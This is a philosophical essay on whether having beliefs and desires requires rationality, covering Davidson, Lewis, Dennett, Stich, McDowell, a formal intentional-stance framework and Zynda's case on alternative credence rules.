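After several years of testing versions of Ramsey's theory, Davidson ran an experiment with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith. Their subjects chose between every possible pair from a small set of options, and did so again in a series of later sessions. The options were complicated enough that the subjects did not notice the repetition and could not remember their earlier choices. The experimenters paid out nothing until the end, so the subjects had no rewards to learn from. Davidson and Carlsmith then looked for cases where someone had chosen a over b, b over c, and c over a.

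These circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. The experimenters also combined each subject's choices from all the sessions and treated the option he chose more often from each pair as his real preference. This method produced almost no circles, even with the early sessions included.

Combining the choices did not guarantee this result. Suppose that a subject ranks three options a, b, c in two sessions, b, c, a in two others, and c, a, b in the last two. His choices are consistent within each session. But he has chosen a over b, b over c, and c over a in four of the six sessions each, so his most frequent choices form a circle. Davidson and Carlsmith therefore learned something about their subjects that could have been otherwise. The strength of the evidence is hard to judge, because Davidson described the experiment in a single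 paragraph and did not give the number of subjects or circles. Suppes remarks that Davidson described it "casually", and that few questions in psychology have been studied more thoroughly than whether preferences are transitive.

Davidson concluded that a theory like Ramsey's, which describes a person's preferences at one moment, could not accurately predict choices over time, because merely choosing changed what people chose later. He could not construct a formal theory to explain the underlying consistency, and gave up experimental psychology.

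The experiment also showed Davidson how easily an observer can interpret someone's choices as consistent. If a subject's inconsistencies fade although he has learned nothing new, we tend to say they were only apparent. If he usually chooses a over b, we may put the exceptions down to mistakes in seeing or carrying out what he wanted. Davidson thought we have to interpret people this way to a large extent to attribute attitudes to them at all.

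Lee thinks he drew the wrong conclusion. She argues that the new results did not force him to stop treating rationality as an idealisation. The subjects' growing consistency was evidence that preferences are transitive in the long run, and the failed predictions showed only that the idealisation did not fit every choice. She compares his decision to treat rationality as untestable by experiment with the way scientists protect a theory that is in trouble.

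As an example of the alternative, she cites the sociologist Max Weber, who recommended studying a stock-market panic by first working out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm. Comparing that with what they actually did shows the effect of the panic. Weber did not have to believe that people are mostly rational, let alone that they must be.

Lee adds that later experiments proved the assumptions false. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky avoided Ramsey's problem by telling people the odds and taking their credences to match. They found, for example, that people reverse their preferences between the same gambles when the outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. A defender of Davidson can reply that the experimenters assumed a good deal of rationality in their subjects, since they could say that a subject had reversed her preference only by assuming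 that she had understood the odds and was choosing what she wanted. This is a fair defense of the claim that people are largely rational, but not of the claim that their preferences are always transitive.

But Lee can accept that experimenters rely on the assumption as an idealization, the way physicists rely on frictionless planes. She and Davidson disagree about a person for whom the assumption fails badly. Lee thinks an interpreter who assumes that this person is rational will get the person's preferences wrong or fail to discover them, while Davidson thinks there are no preferences to discover. The person's choices are the same either way, so an experiment on them can't settle the disagreement, which depends on premise 6.

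### From the interpreter to the mind

Ellis argues that Davidson never supports this premise. Even if an interpreter must find people rational to discover their beliefs, it doesn't follow that people must be rational to have them. Similarly, a comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that every chair has to. Ellis imagines a philosopher who thinks that beliefs are objects passing across an inner stage that only their owner can see. This philosopher could agree with everything Davidson says about interpreters, because an outsider would need exactly the methods Davidson describes.

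The missing premise, which Ellis calls (N), is that for any thinker there is some possible interpreter who could discover his beliefs if she knew everything he would do in any circumstances. (N) means that all thinkers are interpretable. Combined with the premise that everyone who is interpretable is largely rational, it implies Davidson's conclusion that all thinkers are largely rational.

Many philosophers would reject (N). John Searle holds that behaviour is evidence of conscious thought but that the thought could exist without the behaviour. Colin McGinn describes a person who systematically refuses to let experience shape his beliefs, and suggests that he is possible but not interpretable. Ellis adds the case of a man so intent on hiding his thoughts that he would die rather than reveal them. Perhaps no interpreter could discover what he thinks, or even that he is hiding anything.

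Davidson supported (N) by arguing that speakers who want to be understood can't always deceive people about which sentences they accept, so meanings and beliefs must both be public. Ellis replies that this argument covers only creatures that talk to one another. Davidson also argued that only such creatures can think, but Ellis finds that Davidson already assumes that thought is interpretable when he argues for this. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove one of the steps, that a creature could get the idea of objective truth only by communicating.

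Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, could not find a clear argument for the view in either Davidson or Dennett, and thinks cases like this one refute it. A man on a walk sees a rabbit half hidden in the grass, gives no sign of it, and soon forgets. He briefly believes that there is a rabbit ahead, and would say so if he met a hunter. But an interpreter who knew only what he actually did would miss the belief. Ellis's (N) avoids this problem because its interpreter also knows what the man would have done. But no real observer knows that much, so we can't support (N) by pointing out how well people or anthropologists come to understand others.

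Davidson's side might respond with an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes against John Campbell (2020). Campbell describes beliefs that have irrational effects on a person's other attitudes and concludes that rationality is not a condition of having them. The encyclopedia replies that he can describe these cases only after identifying the beliefs, which requires him to find the person mostly rational. This reply works against anyone who argues from isolated examples, but it does not answer Ellis, who accepts that identifying beliefs requires charity and asks whether there could be beliefs that nobody can identify.

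A better response is that uninterpretable thinkers need not be irrational. The man who hides his thoughts pursues his goal very consistently. McGinn's man has beliefs that are cut off from experience, but they might still agree with one another. These examples count against (N), but neither is a clear case of a thinker whose attitudes are mostly incoherent.

Davidson also has an argument that doesn't depend on interpreters. In "Mental Events" he says that the content of an attitude, or what it is about, "derives from its place in the pattern". Suppose a woman has a state that we might call the belief that it will rain. She does not infer from it that the streets will get wet, it never affects whether she takes an umbrella, and she is just as ready to accept that the day will be dry. It is hard to see what would make this a belief about rain, and this difficulty doesn't depend on what anyone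 can find out. The argument needs a further step, because a pattern could fix what a belief is about without being rational. A representationalist might say that the state is about rain because rain usually causes it, whatever the woman infers from it. To answer this, Davidson would have to show that such causes are not enough to make the state about rain.

### Lewis and folk psychology

David Lewis reached a similar conclusion by asking what beliefs are. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagines a man called Karl and asks what makes it true, given all the physical facts about Karl, that he believes and wants the things he does. Byrne points out that Lewis was not asking how anyone could discover Karl's beliefs, and for this reason does not count him as an interpretivist, though other philosophers use the word more broadly.

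Lewis's answer relies on folk psychology, the everyday theory of the mind that people use without studying it. It consists of commonplaces, such as that people who expect rain and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas. Beliefs and desires are whatever states make this theory roughly true, much as the burglar is whoever did most of what the police say the burglar did. According to folk psychology, people mostly believe what their evidence supports and mostly do what they think will get them what they want. States that led someone to do neither would not fit the theory, so they would not be beliefs and desires.

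Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later relaxed the condition for individuals. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. If a defective 58C is in the same state, we still say it stores that number there, even if the state no longer functions as usual in that machine. Karl might likewise believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in most human beings, though it doesn't in him. The correct scheme for attributing attitudes is the one that works best for Karl's kind as a whole. An individual can therefore be very irrational and still have beliefs, but such cases must be exceptional. Lewis allowed that human brains might vary so much that Karl is effectively the only one of his kind, in which case the change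 would make little difference.

Lewis's argument is about what beliefs and desires are, so unlike Davidson's, it doesn't have to move from claims about interpreters to claims about minds. If Lewis is right about what they are, rationality is a condition of having them, at least for most members of a kind. But how much rationality is required depends on what folk psychology includes. People also know that tired shoppers miscount their change, that parents overrate their children and that nearly everyone forgets things. If these commonplaces belong to the theory, the states that make it true will be only as rational as ordinary people take one another to be. The argument also makes rationality a matter of what beliefs and desires typically cause, which doesn't establish that anyone ought to be rational.

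### Dennett and the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett started from how we predict behavior. A woman playing chess against a computer could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but either would take a great deal of work. It is much easier to treat the computer as a player who wants to win and work out which moves are good. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

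Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes Dennett's rules for adopting the intentional stance. We attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the best means of meeting them. Then we predict that it will do what would be rational for something with those beliefs and desires. These rules are advice for making predictions, but Dennett turned them into an account of belief with what he called a "perverse claim", which Byrne quotes. He claimed that all there is to being a true believer is being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict in this way.

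If having beliefs is the same as being predictable from the intentional stance, then rationality is a condition of having beliefs, because a system that didn't mostly do what it ought to do would not be predictable in this way. But the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the two are the same. The success of the method doesn't establish that claim, since a method can yield correct predictions without being what makes them true. A doctor may reliably predict that children with a certain rash will develop a fever, but having a fever is not the same as being predictable from a rash.

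Dennett sometimes argued that evolution gives us a further reason to expect rationality, because natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry may do best to treat everything similar as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. And a way of reasoning that usually gives the right answer in an animal's surroundings may still be logically invalid. Dennett could define "rational" as whatever natural selection favours, but then we could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what an animal ought to believe.

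Stich's main objection is that people are not ideally rational, and that we describe their mistakes without difficulty. When a boy at a lemonade stand hands back too little change, we assume that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat us. Another example is Oscar, an engineer who failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. His data implied that the operation was dangerous, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so if Oscar had been one, he would have known of the danger. But the board of inquiry should obviously accept that he didn't know.

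Dennett sometimes insisted that such failures cannot be coherently described in terms of beliefs and desires. Stich calls this the hard line, and the lemonade stand example seems enough to refute it. At other times Dennett took a softer line, which allows for systems with limited memory and reasoning. But he was uneasy about building mistakes into a theory of belief, and compared it to adding a rule to chess that permits a limited number of illegal moves per game. An illegal move is a mistake only because of the rules, but people who make one are usually still playing chess. So the comparison supports the view that believers are subject to rational norms, but it doesn't show that they mostly obey them.

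Dennett and Davidson can reply that we can make sense of the boy's mistake only because so much else he thinks and does is reasonable. He knows that he has to give change, he can tell one coin from another, and he is trying to get the sum right. Stich partly agrees, accepting that we become reluctant to attribute beliefs to someone who makes a huge number of mistakes, or a mistake that we can't imagine making. His example is Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If Otto says that he saw the light and remembered the instruction but that it never occurred to him to act on it, we look for a hidden motive.

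But Stich explains this reluctance without any ideal of rationality. In his view, to say that Otto believes something is to say that Otto is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it. One way such states can be similar is in what people infer from them, so we have trouble attributing beliefs to someone whose inferences are very different from our own. Since we are fairly rational, people who are hard to interpret will usually be irrational. Stich counts it as an advantage that he doesn't need a theory of what every creature ought to believe. He doubts, for example, that it means anything clear to ask whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect on its right or only that there is food there.

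The two explanations disagree about a creature much more rational than we are, one that sees every consequence of its beliefs as soon as it acquires them. On Dennett's account, it should be the ideal subject for the intentional stance, since it always believes what it ought to. On Stich's account, we should find its beliefs harder to describe than the boy's, because its inferences are so unlike ours.

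## What sets a rational pattern apart from other regularities?

In 1955, Davidson and colleagues concluded that the ordering axioms for preference are at best necessary conditions for a rational ranking, because mountains ranked by height satisfy them too. So do pains ranked by how much they hurt, and the positive integers ordered by "is less than".

Stronger axioms don't solve the problem. Suppose we rank lotteries over mountains by the average height of the mountains they lead to. This ranking satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with height as the utility function, but it has nothing to do with what anyone wants. To find what makes a pattern rational, we have to look at what its elements are, what connects them, and what we say when something doesn't fit.

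### Content

The Matterhorn and Monte Cervino are the same mountain under its German and Italian names. Since Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, it is also higher than Monte Cervino. But a climber who thinks the names belong to two mountains may prefer climbing the Matterhorn to climbing Mont Blanc, and climbing Mont Blanc to climbing Monte Cervino. These preferences would contradict each other if they were relations to the mountains themselves. They are consistent because she is ranking possibilities as she understands them.

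This suggests testing whether the relation still holds when we describe one of the ranked things in another, equally accurate way. It always does for heights, but it may not for preferences.

We can also vary something's meaning separately from its physical features. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and the colour of the letters will matter less than what they mean. To predict the size of the crowd, an observer therefore has to know what passers-by will believe when they read the sign.

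However, a pattern among things with content need not be rational. A railway timetable contains hundreds of propositions about trains. We can sort them alphabetically, but the resulting order doesn't depend on whether any of them supports or contradicts another.

### Inference

A rational pattern in a person's thoughts helps us predict how she will reason about propositions she has never considered before. If a woman believes that her keys are in her coat or her car, and she doesn't find them in the coat, she concludes that they are in the car. If she believes that her train leaves from platform 2 or platform 3, and then sees that platform 2 is closed, she goes to platform 3. In both cases she moves from "p or q" and "not p" to q, and we expect her to do the same with new propositions. Thinking of pepper whenever she thinks of salt would also be a regularity among her thoughts, but it wouldn't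 help us predict what she will think of when she hears about cobalt.

Laws of nature also apply to new cases. Newton's law of gravitation applies to a comet that nobody has seen before. But the comet's path depends on physical quantities such as its position and velocity, while the woman's conclusion depends on what follows from her beliefs. Beliefs are not the only things that depend on one another. McDowell (1998), in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, allows that the concepts of biology may be interdependent as well. According to McDowell, beliefs and desires are special because we can describe how they are connected only by using an ideal of rationality.

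Davidson thought that these logical relations also help determine which belief a person has. Yoo quotes one of Davidson's examples in *The Normativity of Intentionality*. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are certain that she believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and we take a remark of hers to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we are probably misinterpreting her.

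But we can't predict from logic alone what the woman looking for her keys will conclude. She can't consistently believe "p or q" and "not p" while denying q, but she could restore consistency by giving up any of the three. Suppose she believed that the keys were in the coat or the car only because she was sure she had left them in the coat. When she finds the coat empty, she should give up that belief rather than conclude that the keys are in the car. To predict what she will conclude, an observer needs to know why she holds her beliefs as well as what they are.

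A short computer program could apply the rule to any pair of sentences, so it would pass the test of extending to new contents. Whether it would be reasoning depends partly on whether reasoning requires the agent to recognise that the conclusion follows.

### Mistakes

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws implied. They suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, but in that case physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. Scientists revised their list of planets in the first case and their laws in the second, without concluding in either case that the planet had made a mistake.

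Now suppose that the woman finds her coat empty, still believes that her keys are in the coat or the car, and insists that they are not in the car. An observer may have misunderstood her, but if he hasn't, the mistake is hers, and he has no reason to revise the rules of logic. Physicists also sometimes say that light "ought" to bend near a black hole, but they mean only that they expect it to.

Yoo points out that we also evaluate clocks, table settings and livers. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is working badly, but it has no beliefs. So for a pattern to be rational, it must allow for a particular kind of error, one in reasoning or in acting on what one believes and wants.

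Judging a person's beliefs also differs from judging a clock because an interpreter uses the same standards for his own beliefs. A clockmaker judges a clock by whether it keeps time, a standard that doesn't apply to him. Davidson made a similar point about physics, where a physicist has to reason well about quarks but doesn't have to treat them as rational.

### Real patterns

Dennett asks when a pattern is really there and when an observer only imagines it. He illustrates the question with six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on, so that the frame shows five black squares. He adds random errors to the frames. One frame is almost perfect, and another has so many errors that nobody could see the squares.

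Sending a 900-dot frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots break the rule, we can instead send the rule and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The list therefore takes 90 bits, and the rule takes a few more.

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, which is longer than the dot-by-dot message. But a better code, which uses shorter signals for commoner outcomes, needs only about

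900 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 730 bits

plus the rule. If half the dots are wrong, the same calculation gives 900 bits, so knowing the rule saves nothing.

Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. We can't avoid this requirement by calling one of the frames "F" and sending a single letter, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need some names at least 900 bits long. Martínez and a co-author give a more formal criterion in the same tradition, using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given other information.

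Dennett applies the idea to minds with the help of the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell becomes or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its current state if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and in principle we could build a computer out of such groups and program it to play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

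Someone who knew only Conway's rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to do trillions of calculations at every step. Someone who recognised the chess computer could work out a good move for White and predict the arrangement of cells that represents it. He could make this prediction in his head, though it might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage the machine. Dennett thinks we save about as much effort when we predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

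Unlike the savings with the frames, these are savings in calculation. Conway's rule and the starting position already describe everything that will ever happen on the grid, so adding that the computer wants to win doesn't make the description any shorter. Dennett recognises that an observer has to balance accuracy against effort, but he defines a real pattern only in terms of the length of the description. To explain why talk of beliefs and desires is so useful, the definition also has to include how much work a prediction requires.

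### A chess player, a thermostat and a flock of birds

A promising proposal is that a pattern is rational if the most useful short description of it mentions beliefs and desires. Compression alone isn't enough, because the black squares are a real pattern and have no beliefs. Kepler's laws of planetary motion also compress a huge number of observations into a few lines, without mentioning beliefs or desires.

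A chess player meets this condition. Dennett estimates that we can usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves by treating a player as rational. If her move is always among the remaining tenth, we save log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per move, or about 130 bits over forty moves. We can also use the same description for a different player or a computer without knowing how either works.

We gain almost nothing by attributing beliefs and preferences to a thermostat. It might turn the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and that rule describes everything it does. Adding that it wants the room to be at about 20°C and believes the room is too cold would make the description longer but no more accurate.

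It is also unclear why a thermostat's beliefs would be about temperature. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises an earlier essay in which Dennett noted that the same mechanism, with different attachments, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Giving a device more ways of sensing and acting makes it harder to reuse for another purpose without redesigning it, and makes it clearer what its states are about. Dennett concluded that there is no point at which a thermostat suddenly becomes a believer.

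A flock of starlings is harder to classify because it moves in complicated ways that nobody designed. Dennett distinguishes the intentional stance from the physical stance, which explains a system by its parts and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which explains it by what it is for. *Making the "stance" explicit* suggests that none of the three explains the shapes of large flocks very well. But programmers can imitate a flock by making each simulated bird steer in the same direction as its neighbours and avoid hitting them. This short description doesn't attribute a belief or a goal to the flock as a whole, and the flock doesn't contradict itself if half of it turns left while the other half turns right.

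So compression can help to separate these cases, but only if we also ask what kind of description does the compressing. To explain why so much behaviour fits a rational description, Dennett argues that some regularities persist because they are good design, not because they are laws of physics or result from consulting rules. A bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although the bird doesn't represent those principles. Likewise, people may reason sensibly because evolution and learning favour sensible reasoning. Stich's objection that natural selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true, limits this explanation.

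### Does "ought" add anything?

On Dennett's account, two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella, and bet on what she will do. They mostly agree, but sometimes Brown predicts that she will order steak and Jones predicts lobster. Each treats his own failures as noise, and both do much better than chance over the long run. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, even if they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but Dennett objects that people who use different temperature scales don't make different predictions.

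McDowell holds that there is a fact about who is right. In his view, making sense of people is a way of finding out how things are, though a different way from that of natural science. Both involve placing something in a pattern. A scientist shows that an event fits the way such events regularly unfold, while someone who explains an action shows how it fits into the life of an agent who can shape her thoughts and actions by an ideal of rationality. McDowell thinks modern science matured partly by separating these two kinds of understanding, so that scientists no longer read nature as a text with a meaning.

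In *The Two Natures*, Macdonald quotes McDowell's contrast between two kinds of explanation. Rational explanation reveals things to be, or to come close to being, "as they rationally ought to be", while the other kind presents them as an instance of "how things generally tend to happen". We could explain why the woman went to look in her car by saying that most people look there after finding their coats empty, or by saying that, given what she believed, the keys had to be there. The second explanation would still make sense of her search if most people in her position gave up and called a locksmith.

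Robert Brandom defends a related view in *Making It Explicit* (1994), that believing something means taking on a commitment. Someone who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured. Others may ask for her reasons and object if she then denies that it has a colour. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red may be just as reliable, but it hasn't committed itself to anything.

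Many naturalists, who want to explain the mind without going beyond what science can describe, deny that psychology needs an "ought" of this kind. In *Resisting normativism in psychology*, Rey (2007) argues against the view that an adequate theory of attitudes must involve considerations of value that the natural sciences can do without. One argument for the naturalists' side is that "ought" doesn't improve predictions. Two observers might both expect the woman to look in the car because her beliefs imply that the keys are there. If one of them adds that she ought to look there, they will still make the same prediction.

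In *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative*, Schroeder separates the categories a norm provides from what gives the norm its force. A visitor to a kitchen can learn which foods are kosher without thinking that anyone ought to avoid the rest. Similarly, an interpreter could use logic to sort beliefs into consistent and inconsistent ones without holding that people ought to be consistent. Schroeder concludes that Davidson's theory of mind is not normative, although most philosophers think it is.

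This is a good reply as far as prediction goes. The observers need the standards of rationality to describe the pattern, because they couldn't work out what follows from the woman's next belief from a list of her past inferences. But they need only know what the standards require. The "ought" matters when she gets something wrong and we want to say that she made a mistake, rather than that she did something unusual.

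Papineau, in *Normativity and Judgement*, thinks naturalists can explain such criticism too. You ought to form beliefs in ways that lead to the truth if you want the truth, or if truth matters morally in some case, just as you ought to tune your car well if you want it to go fast. On this view, having beliefs does not by itself create any special "ought". Papineau describes an elderly man who avoids all evidence about his risk of cancer because the truth would only upset him, and doesn't think the man is breaking any norm. Those who hold that beliefs are by nature subject to rational norms have to say that the man is doing something wrong as a believer, even if he has good reasons for it.

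The man's strategy does not seem to be a serious failing, but Papineau accepts that his argument works only if we can explain what a belief is about without already using norms of reasoning, something Davidson denied we can do.

Another naturalist reply, from Macdonald, is that biology already has a kind of explanation that involves norms without depending on laws. Biologists explain hearts by their function, which is to pump blood, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective. This standard comes from the history of natural selection. Learning is also a form of selection, so behaviour and thought could acquire functions within a single lifetime. But functional and rational standards can conflict, as in Stich's example of an animal that does best to treat harmless berries as poisonous.

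### A formal version of the intentional stance

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask when an observer may describe a system as if it had goals and beliefs. They leave open whether it really has them. At each step the system receives an input and produces an output, possibly at random. The observer knows the system's policy, which gives the probability of each output after any possible history. Like Ellis's ideal interpreter, the observer knows what the system would do as well as what it does.

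The observer then imagines a world that responds to the system's outputs with new inputs. At each step, this world also produces a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call such a world a teleo-environment. It represents the system's supposed beliefs, because it is the world the system acts as if it were in, and its supposed goal, because it defines success. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment ε to a system with policy π if

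P(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, ε)

for every other policy π′. The actual world doesn't appear in this condition, so a system can satisfy it while being wrong about everything around it.

Every system satisfies the condition for some teleo-environment. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, every policy is equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter condition, that π must be better than every other policy.

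A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy can meet this stricter condition if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output after the same history. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so are they, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine a world in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. A thermostat therefore meets the condition as easily as a chess computer does, which raises the question of how much meeting it tells us about a system.

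The framework also leads to a rule for changing beliefs. Suppose a robot needs just one success. At the first step, it has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and entering room X, and a 0.1 chance of failing and entering room Y. The rooms look the same to it. In X, the left button brings another success, while in Y only the right button brings success. If the robot presses left, its chance of at least one success is 0.9. If it presses right, its chance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. It should therefore press right, although it is probably in X.

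An observer can explain this choice in two ways. He can say that the robot believes it is in Y. To reach this belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new information, the robot would have to consider its inputs and also assume that it hasn't succeeded yet. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". Or he can say that the robot has updated in the ordinary way and has a credence of 0.9 that it is in X, but doesn't care about a second success. Both explanations fit everything the robot does. As with the woman and her umbrella, the observer can change the belief he attributes if he also changes the desire.

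Value-laden filtering always works for systems without limits on memory or other capacities, meaning that if a teleo-environment fits the system now, the updated version will fit it later. This can fail for a bounded system, because its policy is only the best of those it can follow.

McGregor and colleagues show this with the problem of the absent-minded driver. In a simple version, a man has to take the second of two identical exits to get home, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always takes an exit, he leaves too early, and if he never takes one, he misses both. His best policy is to take each exit with probability 1/2, which gets him home with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Once he has passed the first exit, he should take the next with probability 1 in the updated teleo-environment. But he can't tell that he has passed it, so he still takes the next exit only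 half the time. The beliefs and goal that explained his driving at the start no longer explain it after the update.

Updating does work for bounded systems if they can splice any two policies they are able to follow. Splicing two policies means following one until a particular sequence of inputs and outputs has occurred, then switching to the other. The driver can follow the policy of never taking an exit and the policy of always taking one. By splicing them he could pass the first exit, take the second and get home every time, but he would have to remember passing the first.

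An observer can't use the framework to decide which of the permitted attributions is best. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage fix everything except the zero and unit of utility, whereas the teleo-environments that fit a single system may have very little in common. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a system's goals from its behaviour, usually narrow the possibilities by assuming that they know the system's environment. McGregor and colleagues suspect that a better account of bounded systems might help to identify the more natural attributions.

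The framework also doesn't distinguish between beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes a jar holds seven biscuits, but not that the number of biscuits squared is 49. They think a theory that captures this difference would have to represent the form a belief takes and how the system processes it, which might also help explain the system's delays and errors.

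## If almost any behaviour can be made to fit, what does the fit show?

An interpreter who looks for a rational pattern in someone's behaviour will nearly always find one. He decides how to describe her options, when to say that she changed her mind, and what to suppose she wanted. With enough freedom in these choices, he can make sense of anything she does, so he may learn very little about her by finding a fit.

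### Dated options and changes of mind

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, imagines a man called Cyril who chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. Suppose these are fudge, gingerbread and honeycomb, and he chooses at noon, one o'clock and two o'clock. His preferences look circular, but an interpreter can remove the circle by counting each sweet as a different option at each time. Fudge at noon is then a different option from fudge at two o'clock, and Cyril has compared six options in three pairs. No option appears in more than one pair, so his choices can't form a circle.

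The interpreter could also leave the options as they are and say that Cyril changed his mind. On this reading, by two o'clock he prefers honeycomb to gingerbread and gingerbread to fudge, which is a consistent ranking but different from the one he had at noon.

Piper objects that this explanation is always available. Whatever someone chooses, we can say that his ranking changed just before he chose, so no behaviour could violate transitivity. The norm is then empty, and so is the claim that he maximises utility. Asking Cyril for his whole ranking at once wouldn't help, because if he pressed a button marked "fudge, gingerbread, honeycomb, fudge", an interpreter could say that he changed his mind while reading the label.

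Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had tried to avoid this problem by treating a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time. But they also said they would reconsider a charge of irrationality if they learned that the person had changed his mind between choices. As Piper points out, someone who changes his mind after every choice has only a series of momentary rankings, so calling preferences dispositions doesn't help. In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards wrote that experiments on choice would be meaningless unless we assumed that tastes stay constant during the experiment, and he dismissed the problem as a "quibble". Piper replies that this doesn't follow so easily, and that the theory may explain less than its defenders think.

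Edwards seems right about how to solve the problem, and Piper about the solution's drawbacks. Suppose Cyril goes through the same three choices fifty times, always with the same results. One ranking can account for two choices in a row but never for three, so the interpreter has to say that Cyril changed his mind 74 times, always at the right moment. It is much more plausible that he follows some rule that produces circular choices. Amos Tversky, who studied intransitive choices experimentally, conceded that a change of taste can always explain them if nobody repeats the choices.

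So transitivity does exclude some patterns of choice once we assume that tastes are fairly stable. But stability is not a norm of rationality, since going off fudge isn't irrational. The interpreter has to assume that people's tastes are in fact stable, and he needs the same assumption to predict what they will choose. If Cyril's taste for fudge at noon has no bearing on his taste for it at two o'clock, we can't use his first choice to predict his later ones.

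### A utility function for anything

A woman leaves her umbrella at home, gets soaked and swears. Let her utility be 1 for leaving the umbrella and 0 for anything else she could have done. Then, whatever her credence in rain,

EU(leave) = 1

EU(take) = 0

and she has maximised expected utility. If she had taken the umbrella, we would have given the 1 to taking it. The same method works for a stone that rolls down a hill. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that every option maximises expected utility for some pair of credences and utilities.

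This is plainly not an explanation, because we can't write down the utility function until we know what she did. Other cases are less obvious. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, though they save $10 either way. We could say that they maximise utility after all, because they particularly enjoy large percentage discounts. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if we count every impulse, habit and bias as part of someone's utility, then utility is just whatever remains of preference once we have taken out belief. The claim that people maximise it is then no longer interesting.

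Some people do love a bargain, but that love should show up elsewhere too, for example when a shopper buys a brand she likes less because it is half price. An interpreter who attributes a love of bargains only to explain the drive is doing the same thing as the interpreter who gives 1 to whatever the woman did.

### Zynda's case

Savage's theorem applies only to people who satisfy demanding axioms, and it gives each of them a single probability function. That function is unique only among descriptions that combine probabilities with utilities by the expected utility rule. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that if we change the rule, we can attribute different credences to a person with the same preferences.

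Replace each of a person's credences p with

b = 9p + 1

The numbers for the woman with the umbrella now run from 1, for what she is certain is false, to 10, for what she is certain is true, so they are not probabilities. Her credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain become 6.4 and 4.6, which add up to 11. If X and Y can't both be true, b(X or Y) is b(X) + b(Y) − 1, not b(X) + b(Y).

Now suppose that she weights each utility by b − 1 instead of by a probability. With the original utilities of 5 for being dry with an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for being dry with her hands free,

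value of taking = 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45

value of leaving = 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36

These are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 4. Since b − 1 is always 9p, the new rule gives every act nine times its expected utility, and so ranks all acts exactly as expected utility does. We therefore could not tell from any of her choices whether she has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility, or breaks the laws of probability and follows the other rule.

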